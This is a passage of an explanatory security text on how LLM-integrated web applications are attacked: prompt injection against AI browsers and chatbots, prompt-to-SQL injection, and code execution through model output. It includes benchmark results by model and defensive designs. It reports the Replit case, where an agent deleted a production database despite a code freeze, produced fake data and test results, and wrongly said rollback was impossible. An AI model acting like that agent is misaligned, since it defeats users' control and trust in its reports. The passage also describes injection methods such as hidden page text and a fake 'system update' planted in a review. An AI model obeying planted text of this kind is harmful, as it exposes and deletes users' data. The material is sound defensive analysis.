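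AI browsers read pages and act on them for the user, which gives them a great deal of privilege that can be misused. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration by the security team at Brave, which makes a rival browser to Perplexity's Comet. The team hid instructions in a web page, for example as white text on a white background. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, it followed the instructions, which included fetching one-time passwords from the user's email and opening banking portals. The same-origin policy did not stop Comet, because the agent moved from site to site as the user would. An anti-forgery token would not stop such an agent from submitting a form either, because the agent opens the real page and receives a valid token with it.

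Coding assistants also write SSRF flaws into ordinary applications. One of Tenzai's tasks included a feature prone to this flaw. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that all five agents introduced it, so attackers could make the server send requests to any address.

### The TicketOracle experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a small web application with concert dates, ticket prices and reviews, to measure how readily models act as confused deputies. Visitors ask questions of an assistant whose only tool sends a GET request to a given web address and returns the beginning of the response. An administration service on the same machine holds user records and can delete users and events. It listens only on the machine's loopback address, 127.0.0.1, so other computers can't contact it, but the assistant can because it runs on that machine.

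The researchers made the application vulnerable on purpose, so its code does not check which address the model passes to the tool. The attacker has no password and can only chat with the assistant or post a review, but knows that the tool exists and can guess common names for administration pages. The attacker supplies the full address in every attack, so the experiment tests whether the model will pass on an address without testing whether it can find one.

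There were five scenarios:

- Port probing: the attacker asks the assistant to contact a certain port on the machine and infers from the reply whether a service is running there.
- Data leak: the assistant fetches the list of users and repeats their details.
- Deletion: the assistant requests an address that deletes a user and reports the confirmation.
- Blind request: the assistant requests an address that changes data but returns an empty response.
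- Planted review: the attacker hides an instruction in a concert review, and an innocent visitor later asks what people think of the concert.

The researchers tried each scenario ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. They counted the blind request as a success if it appeared in the server's log. In the other scenarios, the assistant had to send the request and repeat the result in its reply, so a trial in which it deleted a user without reporting it would count as a failed attack.

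They ran the four direct attacks and the planted review with an ordinary system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). They also wrote a hardened prompt with a list of the permitted addresses and concerts and an instruction to refuse anything else. The table shows how many attacks out of ten succeeded.

| Model | Port probing | Data leak | Deletion | Blind request | Planted review, ordinary prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
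|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, while every direct attack succeeded against Llama 3.3. The other models were not consistently more likely to refuse more serious requests. GPT-oss never disclosed the user records but deleted a user in all ten trials, and Gemini also deleted a user every time but refused to probe a port. A developer could hardly have predicted these results from the models' general reputation for safety.

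The hardened prompt stopped all four direct attacks on every model, but the planted review still worked on Llama, where its successes rose from six to ten. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian infer that the hardening made the attack on Llama stronger. However, when they tested the hardened prompt, they also changed the planted review, adding a fake system update stating that the list of permitted addresses now included the administration page. Either change could explain the rise.

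All ten trials of a scenario took place in one conversation, so the model saw its earlier responses with each new attempt. A model that has just complied or refused is likely to do the same again. Claude's refusals to probe a port shrank from long explanations to nearly a single word over the ten attempts. A score of ten or zero is therefore closer to one observation than to ten, and the difference between six and ten may be chance. The zeros for Claude and GPT-5.2 are still impressive across so many scenarios, but the researchers did not refine their wording to defeat the models that refused, whereas a determined attacker would.

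The best-supported result concerns where the list of permitted addresses was kept. It was part of the prompt, so the model had to apply it. Ten times, Llama read a stranger's review, treated the list as changed and fetched the administration page. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write at one point that the list catches a forbidden address before the model's reasoning can act on it, which would be true of a check in the application's code but not of a list in the prompt. A few lines of code comparing the address with a fixed list would have refused the request regardless of how the model interpreted the review.

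### Whose order is it?

A user can also obtain other people's data by deliberately asking for it. In November 2025, the researcher Sumit Shah described a shop's chatbot that looked up orders, a case retold by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian. When a visitor gave an order number, the model extracted it from the sentence and the application fetched that order from the database, without checking whether the visitor had placed the order or even signed in. Shah asked for the contact details on an order, "just the digital address", and the chatbot returned a customer's email address. Further questions produced street addresses, including those for several orders at once.

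Every order number had six digits and the same three letters, which left a million combinations. The chatbot did not limit the number of questions, so an attacker could have tried them all with a simple program.

The shop lacked object-level authorisation, a check that this user may see this particular record. This differs from a check on the feature as a whole, because every customer may use the order lookup but should see only their own orders. Security testers call the flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). It is much older than chatbots, and attackers usually exploit it by changing a number in a web address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe Shah's questions as prompt injection, but this puts too much weight on the wording. The model did what the shop had built it to do, and a polite, literal request might have worked as well.

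Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* supports this reading. The firm's testers tried and failed to make a client's public chatbot break its rules. The chatbot then offered to fetch the first hundred entries of a database table. The testers accepted and received a hundred rows of sensitive customer data. The client took the chatbot offline the same day. The chatbot's account could read data that no visitor should see, so a better defence against prompt injection would have made no difference.

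The missing check may lie outside the model's part of the application. Praetorian's *As Strong as Your Weakest Parameter* traces a critical flaw in an internal company assistant to one misconfigured parameter in the link between the chat application and its AI service. In *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, a researcher writing as ferreiraklet combined an IDOR in a separate service with a chatbot that rendered its replies unsafely. The attacker could then obtain the session token of a user from another customer organisation when that user opened the chat and asked a normal question. Neither flaw looks catastrophic by itself, and different teams might well have been responsible for them.

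Even a user's own record can contain data that the user should not see. In their survey of web security, Singh and colleagues imagine an online shop's AI assistant that receives every field of an order from the server, including session identifiers and internal customer numbers that the web page never displays. A customer who asks for the order's "technical details" may get all of these fields, because the model has no basis for leaving out the ones that the page omits. The server should send the assistant only the fields that the customer may see.

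### Checking intention and rights

The easiest precaution against forged requests is never to let a GET request change anything. Images, links and page previews send GET requests, often without a click, and browsers include a Lax cookie with a GET request when the user follows a link from another site. The rule would also have protected TicketOracle's users. The assistant's tool could send only GET requests, so it could delete a user only because the administration service accepted deletions by GET.

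Requests that change something need a token or a check on their origin. Current browsers add `Origin` and `Sec-Fetch-Site` headers, which show the server where a request came from and which a web page can't forge. *CSRF Protection Demo* (Willison, 2026) compares two versions of a small banking application, one vulnerable and one that uses these headers, without tokens, to reject POST requests from other origins. This suits generated applications, because a developer can add one check in front of the whole site instead of relying on an assistant to include a token in every form. URLs that write to an assistant's memory need the same check. The check does not stop a script running in the site's own page, because that script's requests carry the right origin.

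Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian advise against letting the model supply the address when an assistant fetches data. The model can name a concert, for example, and the application can look up the name in its own list and build the address. They also recommend limiting which addresses the server can contact and requiring a login for administration services, even for requests from the same machine.

Authorisation should depend on the rights of the signed-in user, not on those of the model or of the account under which the application runs. In the order lookup, the model may supply the order number, but the customer's identity has to come from the session:

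`find_order(number_from_model, customer_from_session)`

If the order belongs to someone else, the function returns nothing, however the visitor phrased the question. The model must have no way to set the second value, or a visitor could claim to be another customer. A shop that also serves people who haven't signed in needs other proof, such as a code sent to the email address on the order.

This check does not stop an action that the user is allowed to take but did not intend. If an administrator asks for a summary of the week's reviews, and one review contains a planted instruction to delete an account, the deletion would pass because administrators are allowed to delete accounts. Payments, deletions and changes to login details therefore also need the user's confirmation. The application should write the confirmation message itself, taking the payee and amount from the pending request,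 because a model that has followed a planted instruction may also describe the payment wrongly.

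## Database queries written by a model: disclosed, altered and deleted data

Most web applications store data in the tables of a relational database, which carries out commands written in SQL (Structured Query Language). `SELECT` reads rows, `UPDATE` changes them, `DELETE` removes them and `DROP` can remove a whole table. In the shop's order lookup, a developer wrote the query and the model supplied only the order number. Many newer applications let the model write the whole query, so an employee can ask about last month's sales without knowing SQL.

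### SQL injection and the parameterised query

Suppose a website finds customers by surname, and its code puts whatever the visitor types in the place of TEXT:

`SELECT email FROM customers WHERE surname = 'TEXT'`

If a visitor types O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the value early, and the database tries to parse the remaining letters as SQL and returns an error because they aren't valid. In a SQL injection attack, the attacker would follow the apostrophe with valid SQL, such as a condition that is true for every customer, and receive every email address. This works because the application sends the database a single string that doesn't mark which part the visitor typed.

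A parameterised query, or prepared statement, keeps the two apart:

`SELECT email FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`

The database parses this template first, so nothing sent later can change what the command does. The application then sends the surname separately, and the database only compares it with the surnames in the table. A search for O'Brien returns the right record, and the attacker's text matches no one. The method depends on the developer knowing in advance which part is the command and which is a value.

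### When the model writes the whole query

*Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) describes the database chatbot in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications around language models. LangChain fills in a prompt that describes the model as an expert in PostgreSQL (a free database system), lists the tables and columns, and ends with the user's question. The model continues the text with a query. LangChain runs the query, adds the result to the prompt and has the model write an answer in plain language. The simpler version, called a chain, runs one query per question. The agent version can run several, and the result of one query can influence the next.

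If a visitor asks this chatbot for every user's email address, the model writes a well-formed query that fetches them. No value in the query is executed as SQL code, so, as Pedro and colleagues point out, tools that look for SQL injection have nothing to flag. Parameterizing the query doesn't help either, because the model chose the table, the columns and the condition.

OWASP recommends parameterised queries for "all database operations involving LLM output". Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call them necessary for user-supplied values but "insufficient" when the model generates the query's structure.

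OWASP's advice works when the model supplies only values. A shop's developers can write twenty queries with gaps, let the model choose one and fill the gaps, and send those values as parameters. A visitor might still get the model to choose the wrong query or fill in someone else's order number, so the application needs the authorisation check from the previous section. But no visitor can make the application run a command the developers didn't write. Pedro and colleagues put this design first among their recommendations.

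Fixed queries require developers to predict the questions. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on controlling how data flows through agents, objects to them for this reason. A company that wants its managers to be able to ask questions nobody foresaw has to let the model write SQL. Parameters can still stop an apostrophe in a surname from breaking the query, but they don't limit what the query does. That limit has to come from the database's permissions or from code that examines the query.

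### The prompt-to-SQL experiments

Pedro and colleagues coined the term "prompt-to-SQL injection" for prompts that make a model write a harmful query. They built a small job marketplace with one table of users and one of job adverts, and gave its chatbot a database account with unrestricted permissions. They then tried seven attacks, twenty times each, with GPT-3.5 as the model. The last column of the table lists the defences that stopped each attack in later tests.

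| Attack | Success, chain | Success, agent | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a table to be deleted | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Ask for a change to another user's record | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Ask for the whole table of users | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting or preloading |
| Get round a ban on changes in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Get round a ban on reading other users' data in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting or preloading |
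| Plant a job advert that falsifies answers | 100% | 60% | Second model |
| Plant a job advert that changes a user's email address | Not possible | 100% | Query checking or second model |

The first three attacks used LangChain's standard prompt and needed no trick. For the next two, the researchers added bans to the prompt. A short order to ignore the instructions and delete the table failed, but a longer prompt that gave the model a new role succeeded. The attacker could read another user's data just by claiming to be that user.

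The last two attacks are stored: the attacker submits a job advert through the site's ordinary form and hides an instruction in the description. The advert does nothing until another user asks about vacancies and LangChain copies it into the prompt with the other results. In the milder attack, the chatbot replies that there are no jobs. In the more serious one, the agent changes the email address on a victim's account and then runs the query that the user wanted, so the answer looks normal. The attacker can use the new address to reset the victim's password. A chain can't carry out the more serious attack because it runs only one query per question.

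The researchers repeated the attacks on GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to work as agents. Every attack worked on the other four models, but PaLM 2 and Llama 2 didn't properly hide the change to the email address, because they mentioned it in the answer or repeated it endlessly.

A laboratory application with an unrestricted database account is an easy target, so the team also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications from GitHub. Each analyst had up to three hours per application. Across all combinations of application and model, 23 attacks were applicable and 22 succeeded. Dataherald resisted best. Its code blocked any query that would change data, so the analysts could only falsify its answers. The team also trained a small model to write attack prompts, which succeeded in 11 of the 23 cases.

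### What the defences cost

The researchers packaged four defences as an extension to LangChain. Query checking parses each query and lets only `SELECT` through, which took 0.7 milliseconds on average. Query rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds. It replaces a sensitive table with a smaller one that contains only the current user's rows, so a request for everyone's email address returns one address:

`SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias`

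Preloading puts the user's own data into the prompt so that the model does not have to query the database for it. It suits small amounts of data, because longer prompts cost more.

The fourth defence is a second model that checks the query results for planted instructions before the first model sees them. It caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious texts, many of them variations generated by another model, and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. About five malicious texts got through, and an attacker can keep trying. The added delay is tolerable in a chat, although the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. It reports 0.43 seconds per check, but its total of 64 seconds for 60 prompts works out at just over one second. An earlier version of the study, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), measured a delay of 0.35 to 0.51 seconds per question, which is close to the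 lower figure.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a stricter remedy for stored attacks, in which no model that writes code sees the database's contents. The application can run the generated query and show the resulting table directly to the user, who may see a planted instruction, but no model that writes code will. The user gets no plain-language summary, and the query itself can still disclose too much.

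### Newer models and newer tests

All seven models date from 2023 or earlier, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models. When Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in 2026, simple orders to ignore previous instructions no longer worked reliably. However, their TicketOracle application had no SQL chatbot, and they did not refine the prompts that failed. Persistence can change the result. In the 2023 version of their study, Pedro and colleagues could not make GPT-4 change the victim's email address, but in the published version they succeeded.

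Even a model that resists tricks can write a forbidden query in response to a plain request, as in the shop's order lookup, if it doesn't know what the user may do. Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested whether telling the model the user's rights is enough. They invented plausible job roles with rights to particular columns and paired them with questions from three standard collections covering 53 databases, producing 21,502 pairs. The model received the role's rights in the prompt and had to write a permitted query or refuse. For example, a sales analyst who may not see employee records might ask which department earns the most per employee, a question that can't be answered without those records.

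Many systems that scored well without such limits did much worse with them, especially those built on models whose weights anyone can download. Some models applied the rules correctly in their reasoning and then wrote a forbidden query anyway. Further training and worked examples in the prompt helped only a little. The benchmark involves no attacker, so these failures occurred on ordinary questions. Fei and colleagues want the database to keep enforcing the rights, but they would like the model to follow them too, because a query that the database rejects leaves the user without an answer.

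Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Agents Under Attack* that users can combine permitted queries to learn information they aren't allowed to see. For example, an analyst who may see only average salaries can ask for a department's average before and after one person joins, and calculate that person's pay. They tried fourteen attack techniques on six systems, including the commercial services Databricks Genie and BigQuery, and report substantial vulnerabilities. Some attacks slow the database down for other users by overloading it, rather than stealing data.

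There is little public evidence of real attacks. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues write in *Words Become SQL* (2025) that reports of attackers deleting customer databases through model-written queries "remain rare", which they attribute to limited disclosure and how new the systems are. But they list three CVEs in frameworks that ran generated SQL with little filtering. The developers of the LlamaIndex toolkit have fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2024-12911.

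### One missing condition, 40,000 orders

A model can also damage a database through an ordinary mistake. Suppose a shop has a table of 40,000 orders, and a support employee asks the assistant to mark order 31207 as delivered. The correct command is:

`UPDATE orders SET status = 'delivered' WHERE order_id = 31207`

The model leaves out the condition:

`UPDATE orders SET status = 'delivered'`

This is valid SQL, and it marks all 40,000 orders as delivered. The table shows what each safeguard does with the two commands.

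| Safeguard | Without the condition | With the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only role | The database refuses | The database refuses |
| Row-level rules, employee may edit all orders | 40,000 rows change | One row changes |
| Row-level rules, employee may edit 50 orders | 50 rows change | One row changes |
| Parser that allows only `SELECT` | The application refuses | The application refuses |
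| Parser that allows `UPDATE` for one order number | The application refuses | One row changes |
| Transaction with a limit of one row | The application cancels the change | One row changes |
| Backup | 40,000 rows change, and staff restore them later | One row changes |

A database role is a named set of rights. In the 2023 version of their study, Pedro and colleagues proposed giving the chatbot a read-only role and the rest of the application a different one. They later left this out of their toolkit because developers have to set it up in the database rather than in LangChain. A read-only role is the best choice for an assistant that only answers questions, because no prompt can change it, but it is unusable for an assistant whose job includes correcting data.

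PostgreSQL can restrict a role to certain columns and, with row-level rules, to certain rows, so Pedro and colleagues are too pessimistic when they write that permissions apply only to whole tables. The database adds a row-level rule to every command, whoever wrote it. In the example, the rule limits the damage to the rows that the employee may edit, so it helps least with employees who have the widest rights. The database also has to identify the user, but Wang and colleagues warn that agents often connect through one shared account with more rights than the user has. The sample program in the 2023 study connects as `postgres`, normally the name of the administrator's account, and PostgreSQL doesn't apply row-level rules to administrators.

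A parser breaks the query into its parts so that the application can compare them with an allow-list of commands, tables and columns. If the list permits `UPDATE` on the orders table, a command with no `WHERE` condition passes and changes every order. The rule has to require exactly one order number, because a condition such as `WHERE order_id > 0` also matches every order. Even a list that permits only `SELECT` can let through a query that changes data, because some database functions that a `SELECT` can call do so.

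The simplest check for a wrong condition in a command is to count the rows it changes. The application runs the command inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes permanent together or not at all. If the command changes 40,000 rows when it should change one, the application cancels the transaction, and the orders are restored. This works however the model got the condition wrong, as long as the application controls the transaction and the model can't end it. But the count can leave out some deletions. If the database is set to delete a customer's orders along with the customer, deleting one customer counts as one row. Some databases, such as MySQL, also delete a table permanently as soon as the command runs, even inside a transaction.

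A backup is the only safeguard in the table that still helps after the others have failed, though it doesn't prevent mistakes. If the shop copies its database at two in the morning and the mistake happens at four in the afternoon, restoring that copy loses the day's new orders. If the database keeps a log of every change, the shop can restore it to the minute before the mistake. Somebody has to notice the mistake first, and altered rows are harder to notice than a missing table. This is a particular worry when the rows are laboratory results.

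None of these checks catches an otherwise correct command with the wrong order number. If the model writes 31270, the command still changes only one row, and it has permission to change that row. The application can reduce this risk by showing the employee the order before changing it. Since correcting a status is a predictable task, the shop could also use a fixed, parameterised `UPDATE` that always includes the condition, and let the model supply only the order number and the new status.

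### The Replit deletion

The best-known data loss without an attacker happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where people build software by instructing an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was testing Replit. He had worked with the agent for nine days and built his application entirely on the platform, including its database, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post that reproduces a Fast Company article.

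The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told it to show him every proposed change first. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, attributes the deletion to unauthorised destructive commands and adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and false test results.

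The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the agent's access to the database stayed the same. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" (quoted in SFist, 2025). Development is where programmers try things out, and production is the live system. The platform had therefore allowed an agent working in development to delete production data. If Replit had withdrawn that permission during the freeze, the database would have rejected the commands.

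The agent also wrote, as an explanation, that it had "panicked". This explanation is model output and poor evidence of what went wrong, especially since the agent was wrong about the recovery. It wrote to Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the application to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Vanlightly recounts on his website that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes.

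Masad offered Lemkin a refund and announced separate databases for development and production, along with better rollback. With separate databases, an agent working on a new feature can delete only test data, unless someone gives it the password to the live system.

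## Remote code execution: when an application runs the program it asked for

A badly generated database query can usually only disclose, change or delete data, because a database engine runs only database commands. A Python runtime or a shell runs any program, with all the rights of the process that started it. Improper output handling can therefore lead to remote code execution (RCE) when an application asks a model for a program and runs it on the company's server. An outsider who can influence that program can read the server's files, use its passwords and contact other machines on its network.

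### Why applications run generated code at all

A language model can get a long multiplication or the average of ten thousand rows wrong, and present the wrong result as confidently as a correct one. It often does better if it writes a short program to do the calculation. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a framework such as LangChain prompts the model for a program, much as it does for a database query, and then runs it. The user types a question and reads an answer, and may never learn that a program ran.

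Applications use the same arrangement for data analysis, charts and automation, because developers cannot write a program in advance for every request. An employee might upload a spreadsheet and ask which supplier has raised its prices most, ask for a bar chart, or need four hundred files renamed.

JFrog, a software security company that reported a code-execution flaw in the database toolkit Vanna AI, points out that prompt injection is much less dangerous when the model isn't connected to anything that can act. When an application runs the code a model generates, the model is about as connected as it can be.

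### A calculator that accepts more than arithmetic

Python has two built-in functions that run text as code. `eval` evaluates a single expression and returns its value, while `exec` runs a whole program. An expression can call functions, and a function can open a file or start another program, so `eval` is less safe than its restriction to single expressions suggests.

Suppose a canteen's website has a calculator assistant, and a customer asks what three lunches at 7.50 and a coffee at 2.25 cost together.

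1. The application adds the question to the developer's instruction: "Turn the question into one Python expression and reply with nothing else."
2. The model returns `3 * 7.5 + 2.25`.
3. The application runs `answer = eval(model_output)`, and Python returns 24.75.
4. The page displays 24.75.

The next customer asks for the word "lunch" in capitals. The model returns `"lunch".upper()`, and the calculator displays LUNCH. This is harmless, but the server has gone beyond arithmetic and called a function because of a sentence a stranger typed. If the model had returned an expression that reads a file, `eval` would have run that too.

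The developer wrote the instruction in step 1 and the line of code in step 3, but not the expression that Python runs. Whoever shaped the prompt controls that expression in step 2, and this may be the customer or someone who wrote a document that the assistant reads. The developer's instruction asks the model for an expression that answers the question, but nothing in step 3 enforces that request.

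A calculator doesn't need `eval`. The application can parse the text and calculate a result only if it finds nothing but numbers, brackets and the four basic operators.

| Model output | With `eval` | With an arithmetic parser |
|---|---|---|
| `3 * 7.5 + 2.25` | 24.75 | 24.75 |
| `"lunch".upper()` | LUNCH | Refused |

If the parser also permits powers, it has to limit their size, because a short expression with several stacked powers can keep a processor busy for an impractically long time.

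This repair works because arithmetic is a very small language. A data analyst's script needs loops, functions and libraries, and allowing all of those lets the script do nearly anything.

### LangChain's calculator and its two flaws

LangChain's LLMMathChain component was much like the canteen's calculator. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, versions up to 0.0.131 passed the model's text to `exec`, so a prompt injection could run any code. INCIBE gives the severity as 9.8 out of 10. Safety, a company that tracks flaws in Python packages, lists version 0.0.142 as containing the fix.

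By July 2023 the component was using numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions, which are all a calculator needs. However, Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631*, an analysis by a cloud security company, explains that numexpr's `evaluate` function itself called Python's `eval` without properly cleaning the text first. An attacker could therefore still run code through the calculator in version 0.0.245. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) also rates this flaw 9.8.

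Both flaws are in the past, but developers could easily repeat the second. A developer who replaces `eval` with a library function has to find out what that function does with the text, which can mean reading the library's source code.

### A calculation hidden in a form

Langroid is another Python framework for building applications around models. One of its agents, LanceDocChatAgent, answers questions using a query plan, a kind of form that the model fills in. The plan's `dataframe_calc` field holds a calculation on a data frame, a table in a program's memory. For example, `df["price"].mean()` calculates the average price.

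According to OSV's *CVE-2025-46725*, the agent passed this field to an `eval` function in pandas, the Python library for such tables. An attacker who could influence the plan could make the agent run commands and take over the machine. Because a form with named fields looks like data, a developer might reasonably check that every field is present and contains text, but this field would have passed that check even though its text was a program.

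GCVE's *GHSA-22c2-9gwg-mj59* (2025), which reproduces the text of Langroid's advisory, describes the fix in version 0.53.15. The developers now sanitise the field "to tackle the most common attack vectors" and warn about the risk in the documentation, so less common attacks may still work. A stricter design would limit the model to naming a column and choosing from fixed operations such as average, sum and count. That would make the feature much less useful, which is probably why the developers chose to filter.

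### Template engines

Many web servers produce pages and emails with a template engine, which fills gaps in text the developer wrote. In Jinja2, a popular engine for Python, the template `Dear {{ name }}` might become "Dear Ana". The engine evaluates whatever is between the double braces, so `{{ 3 * 7.5 }}` becomes 22.5.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case from a study of agents by Fengyu Liu's team. An application passed the model's reply to Jinja2 as the template itself. An attacker could ask the model to include an expression in double braces, which the server would evaluate. The attacker could then reach the functions that run operating-system commands.

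The repair resembles a parameterised query. The developer writes the template and passes the model's text as a value:

`Template("Reply: {{ reply }}").render(reply=model_output)`

If the reply contains double braces, Jinja2 prints them as ordinary characters. This protects the server, but the application still has to encode or sanitise the reply for the browser.

### A command after the command

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools. One such server, aws-mcp-server, lets a model run commands that manage an account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Snyk, a security company, found that the server would also run other commands attached to an AWS command, a flaw listed as CVE-2025-5277.

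Attaching a command is easy because a semicolon separates commands in a shell. For example, the invented line `list-menus; echo Lunch` would list the menus and then print the word "Lunch". A tool that checks only how the line begins would let both commands through.

An outsider usually can't contact an MCP server, because it often runs on a programmer's own computer. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack that reaches the server through the programmer's coding assistant, which is connected to it. The attacker plants an instruction in a file in a shared code repository. The programmer refers the assistant to that file and asks for a list of the company's cloud storage. The model then adds the attacker's command to an otherwise correct tool call. The command runs with the server's permissions and may be able to use the AWS login stored there.

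The usual fix for command injection is to start the permitted program directly and pass it a list of separate arguments. No shell interprets the command, so a semicolon has no special meaning. But the model could still output a valid AWS command that deletes the storage. Read-only credentials would prevent that, as a read-only role does in a database.

### The parser that ran the tool call

vLLM is server software that runs language models and sends their output to applications. When a model calls a tool, vLLM has to find the tool's name in the model's text and convert each parameter to the right type. For example, the text `[12, 15]` should become a list of two numbers. This conversion is called deserialisation.

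In July 2025, vLLM's developers added a parser for the tool calls of Qwen3-Coder, a model for programming. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* explains that the parser used `eval` to convert any parameter whose type was missing or unrecognised. `eval` turns `[12, 15]` into a list, so the parser would have passed an ordinary test, but `eval` also runs any function call in the text. A server was vulnerable only if its operator had switched on tool calling and selected this parser.

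GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) classifies the flaw as unsafe deserialisation. Any authenticated user who could get the model to put code into a tool call could run that code on the server. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, the developers disclosed the flaw on 20 August 2025 and released the fix, version 0.10.1.1, the same day. Python has a narrower function for this job, `ast.literal_eval`, which accepts literal values such as numbers and lists but rejects function calls.

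Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the impact as important rather than critical because the attacker needs a valid login. That makes sense for a server that only a company's own staff can use. But on a public website, the application normally holds the login and uses it to send every visitor's questions. If one of the application's tools had a parameter without a declared type, a visitor without a login might have been able to exploit the flaw.

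The application's developers could have done little about it, because vLLM ran the text while preparing the tool call, before the application received the call and could check it.

Unsafe deserialisation also occurs in AI software without any model output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2024-11394 in Hugging Face's Transformers library, where a malicious model file could run code as soon as the library loaded it. Checking the model's output would not have prevented this, because the code ran before the model produced any.

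### The LLMSmith search

Liu and colleagues built LLMSmith, a tool for what they describe as the first systematic search for RCE flaws of this kind. They presented it in 2024 at CCS, a major computer security conference.

LLMSmith searches a framework's source code for functions that run text as code, such as `exec` and `eval`. It then traces their callers back to a function that application developers use, which produces a call chain. In LangChain, for example, one chain leads from `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, which sets up an assistant for questions about a table, to `exec`. LLMSmith found 51 chains in 11 frameworks, of which about seven were false alarms. An existing tool, PyCG, found 13 chains and produced nothing for LangChain in more than 24 hours. The average chain had between two and six functions, depending on the framework, so most of these flaws were only a few calls away from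 a function that developers use.

Liu and colleagues confirmed 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers acknowledged 17 of them, and 13 received CVE numbers. The researchers report that the vulnerabilities were in 11 frameworks, but their list names only ten. The missing framework is Auto-GPT, which ran generated code in a container, and they discuss it as a reason for false alarms.

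Most entries on the list were caused by the framework running code without checking it. PandasAI restricted the keywords and functions that generated code could use, but the researchers bypassed the restrictions. They also used a third-party library to bypass a fix in LlamaIndex. These two cases are good reason to doubt any defence that searches Python code for forbidden words, since Python offers so many ways to reach the same function. The list also includes a Langroid agent that answers questions about tables, so the 2025 flaw repeated an old mistake in a different part of the same framework.

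### Fifty-one applications

The team then tried to attack 51 working or supposedly working applications.

| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| Attacker could run code | 16 |
| Attacker could inject database commands | 1 |
| Application did not work properly | 13 |
| Application could not run code | 10 |
| Application restricted what users could type | 3 |
| Application ran code in a protected place | 2 |
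| Other or unknown reasons | 6 |

In 14 of the 16 applications, the researchers could obtain lasting control of the server. In four they could also gain administrator rights.

The one-in-three rate doesn't describe applications in general. The researchers found 24 of the 51 by searching GitHub for projects that use functions already known to be vulnerable, and they could attack 14 of these. They found the other 27 by keyword in app markets, without first seeing the code, and could attack three. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to public source code, which makes a program easier to attack, but their selection method must also account for some of it. The 13 broken applications suggest that many were unmaintained experiments.

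Seven of the 16 needed no special technique. For another seven, the researchers had to word the prompt so that the model would ignore its instructions, and for the last two they had to bypass limits on the code. Some frameworks had a little accidental protection. PandasAI wraps each question in a long description of the table and the task, so the model often failed to act on a short malicious request, though a better-written prompt still worked.

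The tests are two or three years old, and current models would probably refuse some of the prompts. It is unclear how much those refusals would help, because a data analysis assistant has to write programs on request, and many harmful programs look like ordinary ones. For example, an analyst might ask for a script that reads a file and prints its contents.

The developers of eight frameworks replied to reports within a day or two, though fixes often took much longer. Some application developers added protections within two hours, but seven reports to application developers got no reply.

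*AgentLens* (2026) describes a later tool, AgentFuzz, which also extracts call chains but then tries many prompts, varied by a language model, to see which reach a sink. AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, so it can miss attacks that link several weaknesses, each of which may look minor. *AgentLens* proposes a method for finding these attacks.

### Few of the recorded flaws need a model

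Databases of vulnerabilities in AI software are misleading about how common these flaws are. Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 records for 230 open-source components, and five researchers examined how an attacker would exploit each flaw. Only 41 required a model to do something, such as write a query or choose a tool. They classed another 75 as flaws in LLM software that an attacker can exploit without the model. In LLMSCBench, an earlier collection of 1,229 vulnerabilities in the LLM supply chain (the libraries, model files and other components from which developers build LLM applications), they counted 11 that need a model.

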